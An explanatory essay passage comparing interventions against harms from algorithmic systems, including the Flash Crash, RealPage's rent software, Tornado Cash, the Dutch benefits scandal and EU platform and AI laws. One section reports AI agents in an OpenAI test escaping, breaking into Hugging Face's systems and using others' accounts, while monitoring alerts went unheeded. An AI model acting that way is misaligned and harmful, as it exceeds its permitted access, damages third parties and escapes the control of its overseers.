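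Hopkins and colleagues also argue that the people who negotiated the contracts are responsible for the shape of these supply chains, since they could have negotiated different ones. Large customers have some power to insist on different terms. The 156 employers in the pymetrics data had a combined annual revenue of $225 billion. If they had demanded test results for each position as a condition of buying, the vendor would have had a strong reason to provide them.

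American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a possible sign of discrimination if it is also statistically significant, and they apply to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position this way, about one in ten failed for Black applicants, and a quarter of all applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions. Researchers from pymetrics had published a reassuring analysis of all applications together. On that basis, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

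No single rejected applicant could have discovered this pattern, and neither could most of the employers, who saw only their own positions. The vendor, pymetrics, had the records, and outsiders learned of the pattern only because the company agreed to share its data with independent researchers. Their access ended on 31 December 2025.

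## Cases in which someone tried to intervene

The researchers who found that pattern in pymetrics' records had no power to change it. In other episodes, an exchange, a ministry, a court or a company had power over a result that many parties had produced, and either used it or failed to. Asking the same questions of each episode makes them easier to compare: what the outcome was, who noticed it and when, who had authority, which act changed the outcome, and what remained unsolved.

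### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen by about 4 per cent when they dropped another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. They then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent months reconstructing this "Flash Crash". The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) gives the following sequence:

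1. At 2:32 p.m., when buyers were already scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund used a program that aimed to supply 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at great speed, probably bought the first batch. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, but in the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, and the price fell by about 3 per cent.
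3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. Standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it soon began to rise.

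The program's target caused the trouble because it rose with trading volume, even when there were no new buyers. In a hypothetical example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400.

The pause ended the fall in futures prices, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out that futures stopped falling at the moment of the pause, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the official timeline also shows futures recovering before shares.

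At about 2:45, prices had moved so far that the systems of many firms that normally stand ready to trade shares paused automatically. A significant number of these firms then withdrew from the market. Some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices, at which nobody had expected to trade, so a few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel the more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2:40 level. An investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price got nothing back. The exchanges and the regulator could cancel trades because they had a record of each one and a rule for undoing obvious errors.

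Responsibility was harder to settle. In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit". *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) includes a New York Times summary that identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed. The company had obtained the program from Barclays but chose the settings itself. Under Thompson's tests, ignorance would be a weak excuse, because the same fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time it took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

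In 2015 American prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in west London. They said he had placed large orders he never meant to fulfil, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed. The safeguard had therefore worked five years before all the suspected contributors were identified.

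### Brakes that need no culprit

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price movement. American markets already had market-wide circuit breakers, but as the SEC (2010) acknowledged, none of them halted trading on 6 May. The fall was too small to reach their thresholds.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes, and in September it extended the rule to more shares. This was an improvement with an obvious flaw, because a sale at one cent could trigger the pause only after the sale had gone through.

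On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a rule, called limit up-limit down, that blocks trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the limit is 5 per cent either way for the largest shares and 10 per cent for the rest, and it doubles at the start and end of the day. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now halts all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

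The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. The pauses for single shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when there were more than 1,200 of them. Some investment funds hold hundreds of different shares, and traders could not work out what a fund was worth while many of its shares were not trading. Pausing activity in one part of a network can therefore add to the strain elsewhere.

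These rules weaken the authority claim, at least on speed. No regulator could have assessed the situation and decided what to do in the 15 seconds before the pause, but none had to, because people had made the decision in advance. But a circuit breaker needs a place that every trade passes through and a number that reliably indicates trouble.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how, in 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy a second copy of a textbook on Amazon and found new copies from two sellers, each priced at well over a million dollars. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because the second seller did not have the book and would have had to buy it. Together, these changes raised both prices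 by almost 27 per cent a day (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach the peak of $23.7 million.

Prices would have drifted down if the product of the two sellers' price multipliers had been less than 1. Neither seller could have known from its own rule which way prices would move, but either could end the spiral without the other's help. On 19 April one seller ended it by dropping its price to $106.23, and the other's program followed, setting a price of $134.97. Nobody bought the book, so the spiral seems to have caused no losses.

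### One program for competing landlords

People notice a price of $23 million but not a rent that is $50 a month too high, because a tenant sees only her own rent and can't know what it would otherwise have been.

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for blocks of flats. Landlords had used such programs for years before October 2022, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that RealPage's software drew on the private data of competing landlords. The Department of Justice had passed up an earlier chance to intervene in 2017, when it reviewed and allowed RealPage's purchase of a major rival. It sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

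The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords let RealPage's software collect their rental applications, new leases, renewals and occupancy figures, and that RealPage used these records to train its models and recommend rents to the landlords' competitors. It also alleges that rules in the software, known as guardrails, tended to push rents above competitive levels. According to the Department, RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices. RealPage settled in November 2025, so no court ruled on the allegations. Newsday reported that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

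Under the settlement, with narrow exceptions, RealPage's software may not use one landlord's private records when it recommends a rent to a competing landlord, though it may use public data such as advertised rents. RealPage can still train its models on competing landlords' private records, but only if the records are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Its current models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models that learn from private data may not distinguish any area within the country. If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must limit rises equally. Landlords must remain free to reject a recommendation, and any landlord who wants the software to accept recommendations automatically must set the conditions individually.

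A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, and the Department of Justice can extend this by up to 18 months. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the settlement lasts seven years but could end after four. RealPage agreed to follow the terms before a judge had approved them. Greystar and other large landlords have also settled, Weld reports in *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*.

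The case is strong evidence against the leverage claim as it applies to the software, because one agreement with one company changed a program that landlords use across the country. It is weaker evidence about rents, because nobody has yet shown that they fell as a result, and the size of the original harm is disputed. White House economists estimated in 2024 that algorithmic pricing cost tenants in affected flats an average of $70 a month, while the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the figure at about $25.

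Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement a farce. Common Dreams quotes him as saying, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" If the harm came from landlords following the same program, removing the private data would leave some of that harm in place.

Some states have gone further than the settlement. In October 2025 New York banned software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents, whether or not the data are private. The same month, California passed a law that covers every industry. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing a business into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. RealPage has challenged some local bans in court as restrictions on free speech.

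The federal settlement binds only one node in the network, RealPage, so a landlord who disliked the new terms could look for another supplier. New York's law, by contrast, covers every supplier and landlord in the state.

### Petrol stations with public prices

Hepner's objection would be stronger if prices rose in a real market where competitors shared no private data. German petrol stations come close to that situation. Since 2013 they have had to report every price change to the federal competition authority, which makes the prices public almost immediately. Pricing software became widely available to them around mid-2017.

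Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened next in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020). They had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour that suggested a program, such as a station changing its prices much more often or responding much faster to a nearby rival. A station may adopt software because its market is changing for some other reason, so they used decisions by the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

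Margins, the difference between a station's prices and its costs, rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters without a local competitor. If the software had only judged demand better, it should have helped those stations too. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption. These findings fit the laboratory studies in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high, and are more convincing evidence about real markets than any of those studies.

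Assad and colleagues may have misclassified some stations as adopters, and their data do not show which company's software each station used. If neighbouring stations rented the same program, they would resemble RealPage's landlords more closely than they seem to. Still, the prices were public, so a rule against sharing private data would probably not have prevented the increase.

No authority tried to reverse it, so the study is better evidence of an unplanned result than of a failed remedy. A regulator would also have struggled to choose a target. An order to one station would not have helped drivers elsewhere, and each station could truthfully have said that it had looked at its neighbour's price, as petrol stations always have.

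### Sanctions on software without an owner

RealPage could change its program when the government insisted. Tornado Cash is a harder test of the leverage claim because nobody could change it.

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 10 ether, into a common pool. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address by supplying a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The pools are smart contracts, programs run by the computers that maintain the Ethereum blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to alter or remove the main pools.

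In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. Americans who used it then risked prosecution. The project's website went offline, a code-sharing site removed its source code, and the company behind a major digital dollar froze the funds it could reach. Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply, but its pools kept working for anyone who knew how to reach them.

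The Treasury did gain something from the sanctions, because they could weaken the mixer without changing its code. A mixer hides each user among the others. If 100 people have each deposited 10 ether, a withdrawal could belong to any of them. If the sanctions keep 60 law-abiding users away, it could belong to only 40 people, which makes the investigators' job easier.

The sanctions had only a temporary effect on the North Korean group. The analysis company Elliptic reported that the group moved much of its business to another mixer, Sinbad, after the sanctions. Sinbad had operators and servers, and American and European authorities seized it in November 2023. Its closure sent the hackers back to Tornado Cash, which had no owner, by March 2024.

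The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase funded a lawsuit against the Treasury by six people who had used Tornado Cash for lawful purposes. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the unalterable pools were not property. It reasoned that people can own something only if they can keep others from using it, which nobody could do with the pools. The judges accepted that criminals would benefit, but said that updating the law was a job for Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

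The ruling limited the Treasury's authority under one statute, and a new statute could give it wider powers. Even with those powers, the Treasury could only have punished people for using the pools or pressed other companies to block them. The case therefore supports a qualified version of the leverage claim, in which governments could reduce the use of Tornado Cash and make it less effective but could not end it.

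Courts still held two of the developers responsible, although the software no longer had an owner. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two more serious charges. Such trials may deter other developers, but they cannot change the software, and its developers have no more control over it than anyone else.

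Tornado Cash is harder for authorities to shut down than even an open-weight model, because thousands of computers already run it as part of Ethereum.

### An intervention point that nobody used

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal took years to stop, even though there were none of these technical obstacles. The state wrote the rules, paid the money, chose whom to investigate and heard the appeals.

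Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim most of the cost back from the state, but they must pay the rest themselves and be able to prove it. For years, the tax authority treated a small gap in the records as a reason to reclaim a whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €9,000 and could not account for €200 of her own share might have to repay all €9,000. If officials also decided she had acted in bad faith, they could refuse to let her repay in instalments. Tens of thousands of families got into difficulty, and some lost their homes.

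From 2013 the authority selected some cases automatically, using a model that learned to score applications for risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a non-Dutch nationality raised the score, and that the officials who checked high-scoring cases were not told why they had scored highly. But in one of the best-known groups of cases, investigators had targeted the customers of a particular childminding agency. The rule about repayment did not come from the model either, so a fairer model would have spread the harsh treatment more evenly without making it less harsh.

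Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients used that agency, began challenging the decisions in 2014. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but Parliament did not see it until 2020. The National Ombudsman publicly criticised the authority in August 2017 and also recommended compensation.

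The minister clearly had the power to change the policy, and parliament had the power to amend the law. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's claim that the law required full repayment. It then ruled that the authority could reclaim an amount in proportion to the mistake. The relevant law had not changed, so the court could have interpreted it this way earlier. The court later admitted that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

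The explanation is mostly political. In 2013 the Dutch press exposed a fraud in which gangs brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits, and parliament demanded a tougher approach. Ministers and members of parliament had little to gain from defending people the tax authority had labelled fraudsters. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these parents, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Compensation has been slow because officials have had to reconstruct thousands of individual histories from incomplete files.

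Of the four claims, only the one about responsibility fits this case well. For years a parent could ask the official, the minister or the judge, and each could point to a rule that seemed to come from someone else. Arendt would have recognised this as rule by Nobody. Yet a single state was behind it and had full power to stop, so showing that someone could intervene is weak evidence that anyone will.

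### A company that did not know its agents were responsible

OpenAI, by contrast, had strong reasons to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it owned the computers they ran on. It stopped them late because it did not know what they were doing. The dates come mainly from a technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
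| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems | Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test; those on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had been using | It took the service offline and added restrictions; such tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, because it did not know |
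| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led to a wider investigation | It compared evidence with Hugging Face, concluded that its agents were probably involved and stopped the test |
| 21–29 July | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July | It shut down the models involved, and on 29 July another version that it had missed |

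OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. It contained the intrusion and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to an account by Philipp Dubach. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI owned the agents and had the most leverage of anyone, but its containment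 measures came a week later and did not end the attack.

The volume of messages helps explain why people lost track. The roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or about one every six seconds. No employee could have read them all as they arrived, but someone could have acted on the 27 June alert without reading any of them.

The episode also qualifies Hyperdimensional's point that someone could always have found the right machines and cut the power. This was true in principle, but OpenAI took until 29 July to find every running version of the models involved, even though they were all on computers it controlled. The search would have taken longer if the agents had belonged to twenty companies that each saw only their own alerts.

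Like the five-second pause in Chicago, cutting off access did not require knowing who was to blame. A business under attack can protect itself this way, but it can only cut off access to its own systems. During the same days, OpenAI's agents also used accounts and services belonging to others, who may not have known there was any access to cut off.

Nobody outside the industry helped stop the agents, and the public knows about the delay largely because OpenAI chose to describe it. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at the company. Two of the three work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they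 describe as often unreliable. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would also examine whether a developer's planned remedies would work. It is still unclear who could require a company to accept such an investigation.

### Dramatic cases and ordinary ones

It is tempting to rank these episodes by how long it took someone to act.

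| Case | Start of the delay | Act that ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | The fund began to sell | The exchange paused trading | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI's agents | First alert, 27 June 2026 | OpenAI stopped the test, 20 July 2026 | 23 days |
| Dutch benefits | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | The court changed its interpretation, October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
| RealPage | ProPublica's report, October 2022 | Settlement, November 2025 | 3 years 1 month |

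The fastest intervention was the only one that people had set up beforehand, which may well be why it was fast. A statute can also impose duties before anything goes wrong, as the European Union's platform laws do. But the length of each delay depends heavily on the starting point. The Dutch delay was about five years if counted from González Pérez's first cases, and OpenAI's was nine days if counted from the attack on Hugging Face.

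Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June seems decisive now because everyone knows what followed. To judge whether the staff on call were careless, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had seen that month and how many of those were harmless.

A more serious difficulty is that all these cases became famous because something dramatic happened. Suppose that 100 networks of algorithms harm people. In 20 of them the harm is sudden, and someone stops it in 15. In the other 80 it is slow and hard to see, and someone stops it in 8. A historian who studied only the sudden cases would conclude that intervention works 75% of the time, when it works 23% of the time. The rents and the Dutch benefits were slow cases, but people know about them because a few journalists, lawyers and officials persisted, and a slow case in which everyone gave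 up would not have reached the newspapers.

The bias can also make networks look less governable than they are, because successful interventions can go unnoticed. A circuit breaker that pauses trading in a single share for five minutes, with no further consequences, attracts little attention, and a regulator who privately persuades a company to fix its software may leave no public record. Famous cases can therefore mislead in either direction about how governable networks are, but one clear case is enough to refute a claim that something can never happen. The pause in Chicago shows that a single act can stop a chain of algorithms, and Tornado Cash shows that software does not always have an owner who can switch it off.

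Comparisons give better evidence of how often intervention works. Among these cases, only the German petrol study compared many places where something changed with many where it did not. Economists could now study a law in the same way, using New York's ban on shared rent-setting software. Before looking at the results, they could choose buildings in New York and neighbouring states, including some whose landlords had used the software and some whose landlords had not, and then track the rents. If rents fell only in the New York buildings whose landlords had used it, the ban would have had an effect that the settlement with RealPage alone did not.

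## What laws aimed at platforms and AI suppliers have achieved

New York's ban on shared rent-setting software covers one practice in one state. The European Union has three much broader laws, which place ongoing duties on whole classes of platforms and AI suppliers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces all three against the largest companies, so its record is a good test of the authority claim and of whether its orders change anything.

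| Law | Who must answer | What the Commission can do | Highest fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion | Fines up to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | "Gatekeepers" between businesses and their customers | Order changes to a service, fine | €2 billion, doubled for repeat offences | €1.59 billion (Apple, Meta, Google) |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Mainly platforms and search engines that a tenth of the EU's population uses each month | Demand information, accept binding promises, order changes, fine | €1.2 billion | €870 million (X, Temu, AliExpress) |
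| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that can do many different tasks | Demand documents, test models, restrict access to the market, fine | €600 million | Not yet enforceable |

### Orders to gatekeepers

The DMA lists in advance what a gatekeeper must and must not do, whereas a conventional competition case deals with conduct that has already done damage, and often takes years. Outlook India's *Power Play* explains that a gatekeeper runs a core service such as a search engine or an app store, has a significant impact on the EU's market, gives businesses an important route to customers, and has an entrenched position. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above competitors', and it must let app developers tell customers about offers elsewhere.

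In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from telling users, free of charge, about other ways to pay. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either consent to the use of their data or pay. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Markets Act*, both companies have appealed. Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches* reported the largest penalty, €890 million against Google in July 2026, for favouring its own services in search results and restricting developers in its app store. Google had 60 days to comply and said it would appeal.

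The law has cost companies money and also changed their products. Since January 2026, Meta has offered European users less personalised advertising without a subscription. Brave, a small browser company, reported that its daily installations in Europe rose from about 7,500 to 11,000 after Apple began asking iPhone users there to choose a browser in March 2024. Google's objections also suggest that the law has leverage. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, complained that compliance meant removing instant hotel and flight prices from search results and weakening safety protections in the app store.

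It is much less clear who has gained. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) summed up the results in its headline as fines, delayed features and unclear benefits. In a 2025 study funded by Apple, economists found that developers whose commission fell kept or raised the prices of about nine in ten products. Apple had an obvious interest in that finding. But the law was also meant to help developers, who keep the savings when they don't cut prices, so unchanged prices don't show that it failed.

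The Commission has also opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Digital Markets Act ramps up investigations into cloud and search practices*. Designating them would extend the law from the platforms people see to the data centres that many other businesses, including AI suppliers, depend on.

### Platforms that must look for their own risks

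No regulator could inspect every listing in an online marketplace, so the DSA makes the largest platforms look for dangers themselves. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out their duties. They must assess systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal goods or harm to elections, including risks from their own algorithms. They must also reduce those risks, submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling the user. The Commission can fine them, but a ban requires a court's involvement and something close to a refusal to remove illegal content.

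The Commission imposed the first fine, of €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025. It found that X had misled users by selling the blue tick that once marked a verified identity, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers. The company that runs X in the EU belongs to a second company, which belongs to a third, whose majority shareholder is Elon Musk. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission addressed its decision to Musk personally and to all three companies because it regarded them as a single economic unit. This was a sensible way to handle a common version of the problem of many hands, in which an owner is hidden behind a chain of companies.

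The next two fines concerned goods. For the Temu case, the Commission arranged test purchases, and a "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to Summers (2026), in *EU fines Temu $232M for sales of illegal products*. Temu called its €200 million fine disproportionate and said the decision did not reflect its current systems. In July 2026 AliExpress received a fine of €550 million, the largest so far. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* describes what the Commission found:

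- AliExpress never realistically compared the number of its human moderators with the amount of work they had.
- Illegal listings stayed online for weeks after someone had flagged them.
- Sellers whom the company had penalised went on trading.
- The company relied on a single measure of success, which did not record whether illegal listings reappeared in altered form.

Sellers who come back under new names illustrate the leverage claim on a small scale. Removing one listing achieves little if the seller can post another, and *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that many do. An order to the marketplace can work better because the marketplace can check who is opening an account. But a tally of fines, like AliExpress's measure, doesn't show whether Europeans now buy fewer dangerous chargers. The Commission could find out by repeating its test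 purchases each year and publishing the results.

These cases were slow. The one against X took about two years. AliExpress had until 20 October to propose remedies, after which a board of national regulators had a month to comment and the Commission another month to decide, so approval could come five months after the fine. The Commission acted much faster in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards two days after the Commission threatened to suspend them, and by August it had made a binding promise not to bring them back. The authority claim was false in that case. It probably helped that the rewards were new and earned TikTok little, whereas a marketplace's whole business depends on its sellers.

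The DSA also requires platforms to report each decision to remove or restrict a post. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined 353 million reports that eight social networks submitted in the first 100 days of reporting. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X's data was the worst. The disclosure rules therefore produced a large public record, but it was hard to use, at least at first.

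Companies that challenge the law in court have mostly lost. Peers lists failed challenges by Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando to their designation as very large platforms, and by the pornography site Stripchat. The Amazon and Zalando rulings are now under appeal. But Meta and TikTok won a case in 2025 over how the Commission set the fees they pay for their supervision.

The regulator, the European Commission, is not very open itself. Alaphilippe asked for its full decision on X, and the Commission argued that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate (*The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, 2026). Europeans who wanted to judge the Commission's reasoning had to rely on a committee of the US House of Representatives, which opposes the law and published the decision instead.

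### The first months of the AI Act's rules for models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models, explain the models' capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The documentation exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

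Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. So far the Commission has mostly requested information, sending its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises model developers, has opened a channel for reports from businesses that build on their models. This could help with the accountability horizon, since those businesses often notice problems that the developer never sees.

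The attack on Hugging Face was an early test. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings might begin in December but could slip to January. A formal case would therefore open about five months after the attack, which lasted a few days.

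Whether the law applies is also disputed, because the agents escaped from tests and the AI Act exempts some research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the law, say its rules do not cover research, testing or development. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that it would not apply the rules during tests, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading would impose the duty to contain a model only once containment had failed. A better argument for the Commission is that the law requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from development, so a badly designed test could itself be a breach, though a court may have to decide whether the law applies.

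The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* They have to supervise dozens of developers, some of which employ thousands of people. But the Office doesn't always have to find every offender itself. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep "nudification" apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). There may be hundreds of such apps, many from little-known companies, but most people find apps through a few stores and search engines.

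### Who pays when a chain of suppliers causes harm

The fines go into public budgets, so they don't compensate the people who were harmed. Compensation depends on liability law, which the EU has just changed. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own laws, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if nobody can prove they were careless, much as Nissenbaum proposed for some software thirty years ago.

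Suppose a diabetic falls into a coma because her insulin pump calculated the wrong dose. One company made the pump, another wrote its software and a third trained the model inside the software.

1. She can claim the full amount from the pump's maker, without finding out which company made the mistake. She can also claim from the maker of a defective component.
2. If the pump's maker is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer.
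3. If a company refuses to hand over evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also do so if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.
4. Whoever pays her can try to recover the money from the other companies responsible.

This is a good answer to the responsibility claim, because the companies, rather than the victim, have to work out who did what. A company that builds a free open-source model into its product is also liable for that model's defects, even if the volunteers who wrote it are not.

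However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it would not help the tenant who lost a flat or the applicant whom a warehouse company rejected. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the applicant. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's decision. The Commission's examples included discrimination by recruitment software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant can still use discrimination and data protection law, but she has to assemble the proof herself.

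In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholar Chris Reed and his students point out that data protection law holds an organisation responsible for results, whatever caused them. They report that the Dutch tax authority defended its discriminatory scoring of benefit claims by saying that no human had decided to discriminate and that the model was poorly understood. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defence because choosing to use the system was itself a human decision.

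One proposal would divide responsibility according to contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The organisation using the AI would still answer first, but its suppliers would answer for their share. This is fairer than putting the whole burden on an organisation such as a small bank that cannot inspect the model it rents. Having the user answer first would also suit large suppliers such as Microsoft, which funded the research behind the proposal.

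Reed and his students recognise that basing responsibility on knowledge can reward ignorance, because a company that monitors its agents closely produces evidence against itself, while one that hardly looks can plead that it didn't know. Regulators could respond by judging companies on what they ought to have known. Product liability largely avoids the problem because it does not depend on what a particular company knew. That is a reason to extend it to some non-physical harms, though insurers would then have to put a price on harms such as being wrongly refused a job.

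### Controls on chips

Fines and liability work only against defendants that regulators or courts can reach. Controls on computing hardware can work before anyone has trained a model, because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses them to manufacture most of the world's best AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell such chips to China. The rule also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, so it applies to factories in Taiwan. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China.

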